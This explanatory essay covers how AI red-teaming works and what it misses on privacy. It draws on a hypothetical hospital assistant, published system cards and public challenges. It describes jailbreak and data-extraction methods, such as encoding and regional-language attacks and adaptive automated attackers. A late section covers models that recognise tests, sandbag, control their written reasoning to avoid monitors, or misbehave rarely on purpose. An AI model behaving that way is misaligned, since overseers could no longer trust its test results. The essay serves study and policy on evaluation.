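# Red-teaming AI systems before deployment: what regulators expect and what it misses on privacy

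## What red-teaming is and what gets tested

Red-teaming is organised testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make an AI model or system fail, so that its developer can fix the faults before hostile or careless users find them. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *Glossary of Terms* from the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, adds that dedicated teams usually do this testing with adversarial methods, and that they look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. Neither definition mentions leaks of personal data, although a leak would count as undesirable behaviour. Both definitions cover the whole AI system, which includes much more than the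 model.

Red-teaming is one form of adversarial testing, a wider term that laws and technical papers often use for any testing with inputs chosen to cause failure.

### Origins

Red-teaming is older than computing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it instead to the US military during the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. In both accounts, an army assigns some of its own people to play the enemy and look for weaknesses in its plans.

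The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up teams to attack classified systems and report what needed repair. In June 1997 the agency carried out mock cyberattacks on military and civilian networks in a Defense Department exercise called Eligible Receiver. By then companies were hiring similar groups, often called "tiger teams".

Security teams of this sort mostly looked for ways to break into systems. Red teams for generative AI also look for harmful responses, because a chatbot can fail without an intruder. As Gillespie and colleagues point out, a user may get hateful or biased text from a model by accident as well as on purpose, so red teams try to provoke such responses first. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the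 image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, attacked the largest language models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

### What red-teaming is not

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, so the scores are comparable. Red-teamers adapt their approach to what the system has just done, which lets them find failures that nobody thought to list in advance. However, this doesn't produce a reliable estimate of how often those failures occur. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies building on such models, warns against treating individual examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

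In a penetration test, authorised experts simulate a cyberattack on a computer system, network or application. They might try to break into the server that a chatbot runs on, while an AI red-teamer might work entirely through the chat window. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets a standard, policy or procedure. An auditor may well read the red team's findings, but will also check whether the organisation did the testing it promised.

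The boundaries of red-teaming are not sharp. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated attack tools blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarks. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose merging AI red-teaming into cybersecurity red-teaming, from which it came, because attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, argues that people use the term for all AI testing, when it is only one phase of it, and that a legal requirement worded that loosely could be interpreted in almost any way.

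### The layers of a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants a chat assistant on its patient website. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of AI development, and the hospital enters at a late stage instead of building the assistant from scratch.

In the first stage, an AI developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet. Over weeks or months, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not been trained to be helpful. Nobody at the hospital chose the training text, which may include forum posts about illnesses or staff directories with direct phone numbers. Careful filtering can reduce the private material in the training data, but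 some still gets through.

Next, the developer trains the base model on example conversations and human judgements of its answers until it behaves as an assistant and declines certain requests. The result is called the aligned model. Because this training starts from the base model's parameters, the aligned model may still contain material that the base model retained.

The hospital now licenses the aligned model and builds on it. In standing instructions that accompany every conversation, it tells the model to answer questions about appointments and aftercare, and not to diagnose or discuss other patients. It adds an input filter that blocks some questions before they reach the model and an output filter that checks answers before the patient sees them. It connects a document store containing leaflets, clinic timetables and patients' letters. When a patient asks something, software searches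 the store and places the relevant passages in the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can therefore use the letters during a conversation without having been trained on them. Finally, the hospital connects tools that let the assistant look up a test result or move an appointment.

An AI model is the trained network, while an AI system includes the model and the components around it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. EU law makes a similar distinction, which affects what developers must prove.

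A system-level test goes through the finished product, with the access that a patient or an outside attacker would have. A model-level test examines the model directly. They reach different layers:

| Layer | System-level test, through the patient website | Model-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Out of reach, since the site runs the aligned model | Reaches it, if the developer supplies it |
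| Aligned model | Reaches it only through the other layers | Reaches it directly |
| Instructions | Tests them in use | Leaves them out |
| Input and output filters | Tests them in use | Leaves them out |
| Document store | Tests what the tester's account can get at | Leaves it out |
| Connected tools | Tests what the tester's account can get at | Leaves them out |

Many faults are best found by testing the website. If the hospital has set a permission wrongly and one patient's account can open another's letters, no amount of testing the model will reveal it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's operations, presents attacks on complete systems as the purpose of red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams spend too much effort on models and too little on what surrounds them.

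Testers cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a model contains someone's personal data. Suppose a tester asks the hospital's assistant for the home address of a named man who has never been a patient, and the assistant declines. The address may never have been in the training data, or the model may not have retained it. The model may also have retained the address but learned in alignment training to decline such requests. The hospital's instructions may have ruled out the subject, or a filter may have blocked the question or the answer. The tester sees the same result in all of these cases, and in most of them the address is still in the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with dangerous capabilities, where safeguards in the released product can hide what the model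 is able to do.

Microsoft's guide recommends testing both the supplied model, through an API, and the application, through its user interface, before and after safeguards are in place. The guide calls the supplied model a "base model", which here would usually mean the aligned one. Testing through the API bypasses the hospital's layers, but the supplier's filters may still be running, and API access does not by itself give the tester anything more than text.

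### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn also depends on what the tester is allowed to see.

A tester with query-only access, often called black-box access, can send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors should never have less. One advantage is that the results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice.

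Access to probabilities goes a step further. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An ordinary user sees only the tokens the software picked. Suppose that after a certain opening, the model gives a real person's phone number a probability of 1 in 1,000. A tester who can only query the model and samples 100 independent continuations will miss the number about nine times in ten, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.90. A tester who can see the probabilities, and who knows which number to look for, can calculate that probability without waiting for the number to appear. Measures of memorization, a model's retention of specific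 training examples, build on such calculations.

A tester with white-box access, meaning access to the full parameters, can follow and alter the model's internal calculations and train it further to see what comes out. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods exposed behaviour that testing by inputs and outputs missed. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model by downloading the parameters its developer has published. Other developers are wary of granting it, partly because outsiders can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities alone.

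Access to training data is separate from this ladder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and documentation, and Charnock and colleagues treat it as information about the model, which a developer may disclose in outline or in detail. The separation makes sense for privacy because a tester with access to every parameter may get a convincing name and phone number out of a model and still not know whether the model reproduced a record or made one up. With the training data, the tester can check, and can also choose which records to try to extract.

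"Grey-box" has more than one meaning. Charnock and colleagues use it for partial access to the model's internals, such as probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, which is about investigating AI incidents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use it for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and can see the prompts, document store and tool logs but not the parameters or training data. The hospital is in exactly this position. It can inspect everything it built but not the model, which may contain strangers' data. The developer can examine the model but would not normally see the patients' letters. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an outside regulator typically starts with queries alone.

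### Three kinds of privacy vulnerability

The hospital's assistant could expose personal data in three ways, and they sit in different places.

**The model reveals training data.** A forum post about someone's illness, written years before the hospital bought the system, could reappear in an answer to a stranger. The EU's data protection authorities agree on common positions through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to supply it, and that people can sometimes obtain it by accident.

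**The system reveals data it holds or can access.** The data is in the document store or behind a tool, and the leak may come from a wrong permission or an instruction that an attacker overrode. Replacing the model with one trained on no personal data would not prevent the leak.

**The model infers facts about a person from innocent text.** A patient who mentions night shifts, a bus route and a food to avoid while taking a new medicine may reveal their occupation, neighbourhood and diagnosis without stating any of them. No stored record leaks, so a search for copied text finds nothing. The EDPB observes that developers often design models trained on personal data to draw conclusions about people other than those in the training data.

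Suppose the hospital hires a red team. Its members attack the assistant through the patient website for two weeks and extract no personal data, and the hospital files their report as evidence that the product is safe to release. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, because faults often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. The test shows only that this team found no leak through the website in two weeks. The parameters may still contain the man's address, though he has no account with the hospital and will never hear of the test.

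## How a red-teaming exercise is run and what its result shows

Much of what the hospital's red team can find depends on choices the hospital makes before the two weeks begin. The organisers decide what counts as a failure, who might cause one, and what the testers may use. After the attacks, someone has to judge the answers, fix the faults and test again. Any of these steps can go wrong and still leave the final report looking reassuring.

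### Choosing the harms and the attacker

The organisers start from a description of the product and its users, and they should finish with a list of harms specific enough to act on. For example, testers can attempt "the assistant shows one patient another patient's letter", and graders can recognise it if it happens, whereas "privacy" is too vague for either purpose.

Microsoft advises letting testers explore freely at first, then compiling a list of harms from what they find and using it to guide later rounds. A list written in advance contains only what its writers thought of. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would name. It adds that the popular lists of AI risks are too general for most real settings. The hospital's staff would naturally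 think of their patients' privacy, but they could easily leave out the man who has never been a patient but whose address may be in the model. Nobody would then look for his address, and the report would read much the same as if the team had looked and found nothing.

The organisers also need a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. A curious patient with one account and a free evening might try to look up a neighbour. A criminal who sells medical records might work for months with several accounts and paid software. If the hospital tests only against the curious patient, the result doesn't cover the criminal. But a team can also spend its fortnight on an elaborate attack and never try an ordinary one. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

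They also object that many AI companies bring in a red team only after building a system. By then the hospital has connected patients' letters to the assistant. The testers can report the consequences, but it is late to ask whether the assistant needed the letters.

### Setting access and budget

The organisers then choose which version of the system the testers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted users. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

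Testers can easily mistake which version of a model they are testing. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. A tester who overlooked this would attribute the older model's answers to the newer one. Microsoft asks teams to state which endpoint (the connection to the model) they tested, and to consider repeating the tests on the endpoint customers use.

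The budget limits the testers' hours, requests or money, and organisers usually add rules of conduct. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates and promotes the digital economy, banned brute-force attacks and collaboration between testers in its 2026 exercise (*Challenge Report*, 2026). Such rules keep a shared platform running and a contest fair. Real attackers can ignore them, so the result shows how the product withstands more restrained attackers than it will face.

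### Recruiting the testers

Staff know the product and can see more of it than anyone else, but they share its designers' assumptions. Kennedy and colleagues describe the worry that in-house teams are too uniform and not sufficiently "blinded", meaning they know too much about what they are testing. Majumdar and colleagues add that few employee red-teamers have much training in languages, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English.

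For a chatbot that helps health care providers, Microsoft suggests including medical experts on the red team, who would notice a dangerous answer that a security specialist might miss. It also recommends including ordinary users who had no part in the development and aren't trying to break anything.

A NIST pilot shows why these ordinary users are useful. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe how five organisations submitted seven applications, which people tested both as adversaries and as normal users. In the results NIST (2025) published, an application meant to discuss television series without revealing the plot scored 3.55 under red-teaming and 4.29 in ordinary use, on a ten-point scale where higher means riskier. The gap is only suggestive, because the scores mix graders' judgements with testers' own impressions.

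Opening a red-teaming exercise to the public brings in more testers and a wider variety of them, but the number who sign up overstates how much testing is done. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest in September 2025 for which 504 people registered and 217 actively took part. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one. The success rate on tasks that involved extracting protected data was roughly 75%.

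Prizes also influence what people look for. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave contestants a reason to trim attacks that already worked. IMDA gave the most points to whoever solved a challenge first, which discouraged spending the whole event on one slow, difficult attack.

### Attacking by hand and with automated tools

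A person testing a system by hand can follow a hunch, notice an odd phrase in an answer and change course. But manual testing is slow, and people tire. Some of the material is distressing, and Majumdar and colleagues warn of psychological harm to testers.

Testers use automated tools to run attacks in large numbers. Usually, one language model plays the attacker, reads the target's replies and adjusts its next attempt. Anthropic's in-house attacker may call the target up to 400 times. It is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A separate program checks whether the attacker reached its goal. According to SC Media, the attacker's success rate in this kind of test was 5.4% against Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that the tasks were mostly simple and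 unlike real hacking.

An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts and still cover only a narrow range of attacks, because it depends on the strategies its makers gave it and on the skill of the model making the attempts. If the hospital bought such a tool, it might try every known way of overriding the assistant's instructions but never send a question about a named person.

Microsoft recommends that testers log the date, the input, the output and an identifier, so that someone else can reproduce the finding. It also suggests a shared spreadsheet where testers can read one another's examples, which spreads good ideas and avoids duplicate work. But if testers copy each other, their attempts are no longer independent, which weakens any statistics drawn from them.

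### Grading the outputs

Graders then have to decide which answers are failures, which is hard. If the hospital's assistant gives a stranger a real person's correct surname and street but the wrong house number, one grader might call the answer a leak, while another might say the assistant made it up.

The result of a red-teaming exercise depends on what counts as a failure. NIST counted a violation when an application released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. An assistant that refuses everything would fail whenever it was asked for permitted content, but it would get a perfect score if only leaks counted. In the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack on an AI agent won points only if the agent also completed the legitimate user's task. The paper's main results drop that condition, so they include as successes some attacks that earned no points in the contest.

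An attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 8,648 successful attacks. That is about 3% of the 271,588 chats, or about 13% of the 67,634 attempts that people chose to submit.

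In NIST's pilot, four graders made 964 risk assessments of recorded conversations. On whether the application had broken a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In the other 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question irrelevant. The failure rate is 29% excluding the undecided cases and 40% counting them all as failures. NIST also gives a smaller set of answers after calibration, the step in which graders settle how to apply a definition. That set has 49 yes and 218 no answers, a failure rate of 18%. The two sets differ in size and perhaps in content, so calibration may not explain the whole drop.

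When failures are rare, a high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about which answers are failures. Suppose two graders read the same 100 answers from the hospital's assistant and each marks five as leaks, but they have only two of those in common. They agree on 94 of the 100 answers, yet they disagree on six of the eight that at least one of them marked as a leak.

No team can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so language models do much of the grading. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes a grader for one family of attacks that was right 92% of the time. Suppose a grader that is 92% accurate on both safe and unsafe answers reads 10,000 answers, 10 of which are real leaks. It would catch about nine of the leaks but also flag about 800 harmless answers, and a person would have to read all the flagged answers to find the nine. The paper cites research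 that favours combining human and model graders.

The grader may also not be independent. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, a model has to break into software through a particular flaw. A program confirms that the break-in worked, but the model being tested also judges whether it used the intended flaw.

**Randomness.** Language models pick words partly by chance, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and a leak on the next. IMDA's testers saw this repeatedly, and IMDA warns developers not to treat a single refusal as evidence of security. If a question makes the hospital's assistant leak one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Asking ten separate times would reveal the problem about 89% of the time. Lempinen and colleagues recommend repeating each test under the same conditions and combining the results, although every repetition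 costs money that could have paid for a new attack.

### Reporting, fixing and retesting

Microsoft suggests a short report after each round, with the main problems, the raw data and the plan for the next round. The developer then decides what to fix. A wrong permission is easier to correct than unwanted answers from the model, for which the developer may retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter. A filter may stop the leak that the testers found but leave the data in the model.

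The retest should show that the repair worked and did no damage elsewhere. Majumdar and colleagues regard red-teaming without this follow-up as performative. If the hospital adds a filter that blocks home addresses, testers should check that patients can still get the clinic's address.

OpenAI retested its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against attacks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed collection of attacks aimed at getting help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. The new rounds still matter, because a developer that trains repeatedly against known attacks can score better on them without becoming equally resistant to new ones.

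The test may also change between rounds. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two broken tasks from its automated test, added seven new ones and replaced a grader with a newer model. It then retested the older models because their earlier scores were no longer comparable.

### A laboratory's exercise: Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 card shows how these steps fit together. Anthropic tested whether a determined user could get past Fable 5.1's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. It ran its automated attacker eight times against each of four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It also brought in three outside organisations.

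Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task required a working attack on a publicly documented software flaw. The testers never got one from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 "candidate breaks". Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had obtained material, each piece of which Anthropic considers acceptable on its own. Four of those ten sessions led to a working attack, with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps and that such models could probably do as well without help.

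The same 74 hours produced eleven breaks, four or none, depending on the definition. Anthropic's reading is defensible, since a safeguard that blocked every harmless component of an attack would also block a lot of legitimate work. But Anthropic both wrote the policy and decided what counted as breaking it, though it published enough detail for readers to count the breaks under a different definition.

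The second organisation, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automated, and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker trained partly on techniques from public competitions. In one test, the attacker tried 200 questions seeking harmful or potentially harmful information and got useful answers to two. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a jailbreak being a method of bypassing safeguards. It judges severity by how much the method helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. It also said it doesn't expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

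The card is more than 200 pages long. None of its section headings concerns recovering personal data from the model's training, and the 74 hours were spent on a different harm.

### A public exercise: Singapore, 2026

Kennedy and colleagues argue that governments should organise red-teaming by the public, because in-house teams miss problems a varied group would find and smaller developers can't afford expert testers. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that ran the exercises they describe, so they are not neutral about the idea.

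Three exercises from late 2024 show how red-teaming is run. The red-teaming part of NIST's pilot was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The team for the second exercise came from the 30 highest scorers and attacked office software from four companies at a security conference. In the third, held in Singapore, experts from nine Asian countries tested four language models for harmful stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* page reports more than 1,000 successful prompts.

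In January 2026 IMDA ran a second challenge, this time on data leaks. More than 80 testers from 14 countries took part, with backgrounds including AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. After a training session, they had three hours to attack seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in a language of their region. The organisers hid a secret string, or flag, in each application, using a different one for each tester. This solved much of the grading problem, since a tester either submitted the right string or didn't.

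Every tester succeeded at least once in English and once in the regional language, but only six people completed all the challenges. IMDA grouped the attacks by the weakness they exploited and gave success rates as a share of attempts:

| Weakness | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise the same intent across languages and dialects | 48% | 59% |
| Reacting differently when the text is written or encoded differently | 22% | 53% |
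| Deferring to authority, politeness or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Putting the user's framing ahead of the safety rules | 46% | 47% |

The second row has the widest gap. In one case, a tester needed 58 attempts to extract a secret in English but only one in Khmer. Vietnamese testers finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. A hospital that tests its assistant only in English therefore learns little about how the assistant will respond to a patient who writes in another language.

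These rates do not estimate how often commercial products leak, because the organisers built some of the applications with almost no protection and each country's regional test used one of two fairly small models. A difference between two countries may therefore come from the model as well as the language. Because the flags were in the applications' instructions, files and connected services, the challenge measured how well a system protects secrets it holds, not whether a model reveals data from its training.

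### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the hospital's team makes 3,000 attempts to extract personal data and every one fails. What does this say about the true failure rate?

Call that rate p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

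Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three. For n = 3,000 tests, it gives 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 3,000 tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

At a rate of 0.1%, there could be up to 10,000 leaks if the assistant answers 10 million similar queries. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the team cannot tell from the test. To bring the limit down to 10 leaks in 10 million queries, the team would need about 3 million attempts without a leak.

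The calculation also assumes that the graders catch every failure. If they overlook half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Another assumption is that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true in red-teaming. Suppose the 3,000 attempts were 30 ideas, each tried in 100 slightly different wordings that nearly always succeed or fail together. The team would then have closer to 30 observations than 3,000, and the limit would rise to about 10%. Similarly, the rule of three would put the failure rate for the 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs below 0.05% only if the prompts were independent and resembled what real attackers send.

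An average failure rate can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose the model leaks in one query out of 100,000, and every leak is the same man's address. The hospital would easily meet its 0.1% limit, even though the failure rate for queries about that man might be close to 100%.

### Attackers who adapt

The limit of 0.1% applies to queries drawn in the same way as those in the test. An attacker looks for queries that work instead of drawing them at random, and when he finds one he uses it again and perhaps tells others. If a single unusual wording makes the assistant leak every time, 3,000 random attempts will almost certainly miss it, and once attackers know that wording, the assistant could leak in more than 0.1% of queries.

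An attacker who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against Astra and 95% against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so these estimates are too high for someone who repeats a hopeless request and too low for someone who learns from each refusal.

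*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%, and every model failed at every type of behaviour the contest targeted. When the researchers replayed a selected subset of the attacks, the success rate against most models came close to 100% within ten queries. At a 3.4% success rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success only about 29% of the time. The replayed attacks did better because they had been selected, and real attackers also select their attacks.

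Defences have improved since then, as the scores for the 2026 models show. But they can look stronger than they are if testers don't adapt their attacks to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that attackers who tailored their methods to each defence got past defences that had seemed sound.

Some testers now report what an attack costs instead of how often it succeeds. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to defeat them reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could defeat those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. A cost estimate suits an adaptive attacker better than a success rate does, because it includes the work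 of searching for an attack that succeeds. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows only that FAR.AI's effort was not enough to defeat their safeguards, and someone may soon find a cheaper method.

### What outside testers are able to find

In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the think tank IAPS recommends giving outside testers sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources, most of which developers control.

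Time is the easiest to compare. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1, which is less than two working weeks for one person. If 1,000 people each spend one four-hour evening trying to break a product after its release, they put in 4,000 hours, more than fifty times as many. Outside testers are usually more skilled than the average attacker, which makes up for some of the difference but probably not all of it.

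Testers' access also limits what they can find, because testing the website and testing the model reach different layers of the system. If the developer supplies an early version and then keeps training it, the test describes a different model from the one people will use.

Independence is harder to establish. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and it engages the outside testers whose results it publishes. Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 for Anthropic's card, publishes rankings of models from Anthropic and Anthropic's competitors, and hosts competitions, at least one of which had AI developers among its sponsors. A firm that hopes for more work has a reason not to embarrass its client, and the client usually decides which findings are made public. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding.

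A case from 2026 shows the last problem. The testing firm Irregular worked for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and models from all four breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue and told the four companies in late July. The companies disclosed it separately, and Google came last, in September. Until then, someone who had read only the first announcement could have mistaken a shared problem for one company's error.

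### Models that recognise tests

All the reasoning so far depends on a model behaving in a test as it would in real use, which has become less safe to assume. Bengio and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

Tests are often recognizable as tests. The people in them have stock names, the documents are suspiciously short, and the opportunity to misbehave comes at a convenient moment. The requests can also be unrealistic, since a real patient rarely asks a hospital's assistant for 50 strangers' addresses in a row. A model that detects such signs may be more cautious than it would be with an ordinary user, and the test will then understate the risk. The test can also overstate the risk if the model treats the scenario as fiction and discloses information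 it would otherwise withhold.

Developers have started to check models for awareness of being graded and for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic looked for both in its review of Mythos 5.1's training. It checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned being graded ("verbalized grader awareness") and examined the model's internal workings. It found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

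A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in this reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model that can control its written reasoning could recognise a test without showing any sign of it there.

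Anthropic also measures whether its models can deliberately take an action very rarely. A model that deliberately misbehaved once in 100,000 conversations would pass a test of 3,000 conversations about 97% of the time. A larger sample would be more likely to catch it. But if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 3 million attempts without misbehaviour would be no more informative than 3,000, because they would all share the same bias. Testers then have to make the test harder to distinguish from real use, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

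## Why regulators ask for testing before release

A regulator who knows all these weaknesses might still ask for red-teaming, because the alternatives are often worse. The argument for it combines several claims, some stronger than others.

### The argument for a duty to test

Developers know far more about their models than regulators do. The hospital's supplier knows roughly what text it trained the model on, how it filtered that text and what went wrong in its own tests, while a regulator may have access only to the chat window. Requiring the supplier to test the model and hand over the results would narrow this gap but not close it, because Kennedy and colleagues observe that most people who can run expert red-teaming at scale work for the AI labs. The regulator would still depend on evidence from the company it oversees. Companies that build on someone else's model face a similar problem.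 Kennedy and colleagues warn that they may be unable or unwilling to test it thoroughly, and may simply trust that it is safe.

Some harms cannot be undone. If a hospital's AI assistant gives a man's address to a stranger, the hospital can fix the assistant but cannot make the stranger forget the address. A model's parameters are just as hard to recall once they are public. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, someone posted the parameters online, and anyone who downloaded them could keep a copy. A developer that publishes parameters on purpose has the same problem if testers later find personal data in them. The supplier of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, so the only data it cannot take back is what has already leaked. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

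Whether a test is worth its cost also depends on how likely it is to find the fault. Let p be the chance that the product has a serious flaw, d the chance that testers find it in time for a repair, H the harm that nobody could undo after release, and C the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile when

p × d × H > C

Suppose the hospital's assistant has a 5% chance of a flaw that would do $2 million of permanent harm, and a red team costs $30,000. If the team would find the flaw 60% of the time, the expected saving is $60,000, twice the cost. If it would find the flaw only 5% of the time, the expected saving is $5,000. A regulator worried about permanent harm therefore needs a test that can detect that harm. A test through the patient website may have little chance of revealing an address stored in the model's parameters.

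Benchmarks are cheaper than red-teaming, but they don't imitate hostile users. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Andrew Eichen adds that a generative model's output depends heavily on context and on small changes in wording, which makes it hard to anticipate every failure with traditional risk assessments. This is a good reason for regulators to ask for red-teaming alongside benchmarks, but not in place of them, since a regulator comparing two companies needs results that both obtained in the same way.

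A duty to test is also easier to write than a limit. A water regulator can set a maximum concentration of lead because scientists know what lead does and laboratories agree on how to measure it. There is no accepted figure for how many leaks per million answers are tolerable, and red teams count failures in different ways. Eichen suggests that governments could list the outcomes that worry them most and require independent testers to look for them. He compares this to health care and autonomous vehicles, where regulators use independent tests or audits because statistics don't fully capture performance. A drug regulator, however, reviews the trial results and decides whether the company may sell the drug, whereas a bare duty to test leaves the release decision to the developer.

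Finally, some laws already require organisations to prove that they comply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to follow its principles on personal data and to be able to demonstrate that it does. If an authority asks how the hospital knows that its assistant protects patients, the hospital needs more evidence than an absence of complaints. Test results are an obvious form of evidence, although the GDPR does not mention red-teaming or treat any particular test as sufficient.

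### From voluntary promises to a US order

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A mass red-teaming event at DEF CON followed a month later with White House support, and eight more companies made the same commitments in September. The government could penalise a company that tested badly or not at all only through publicity.

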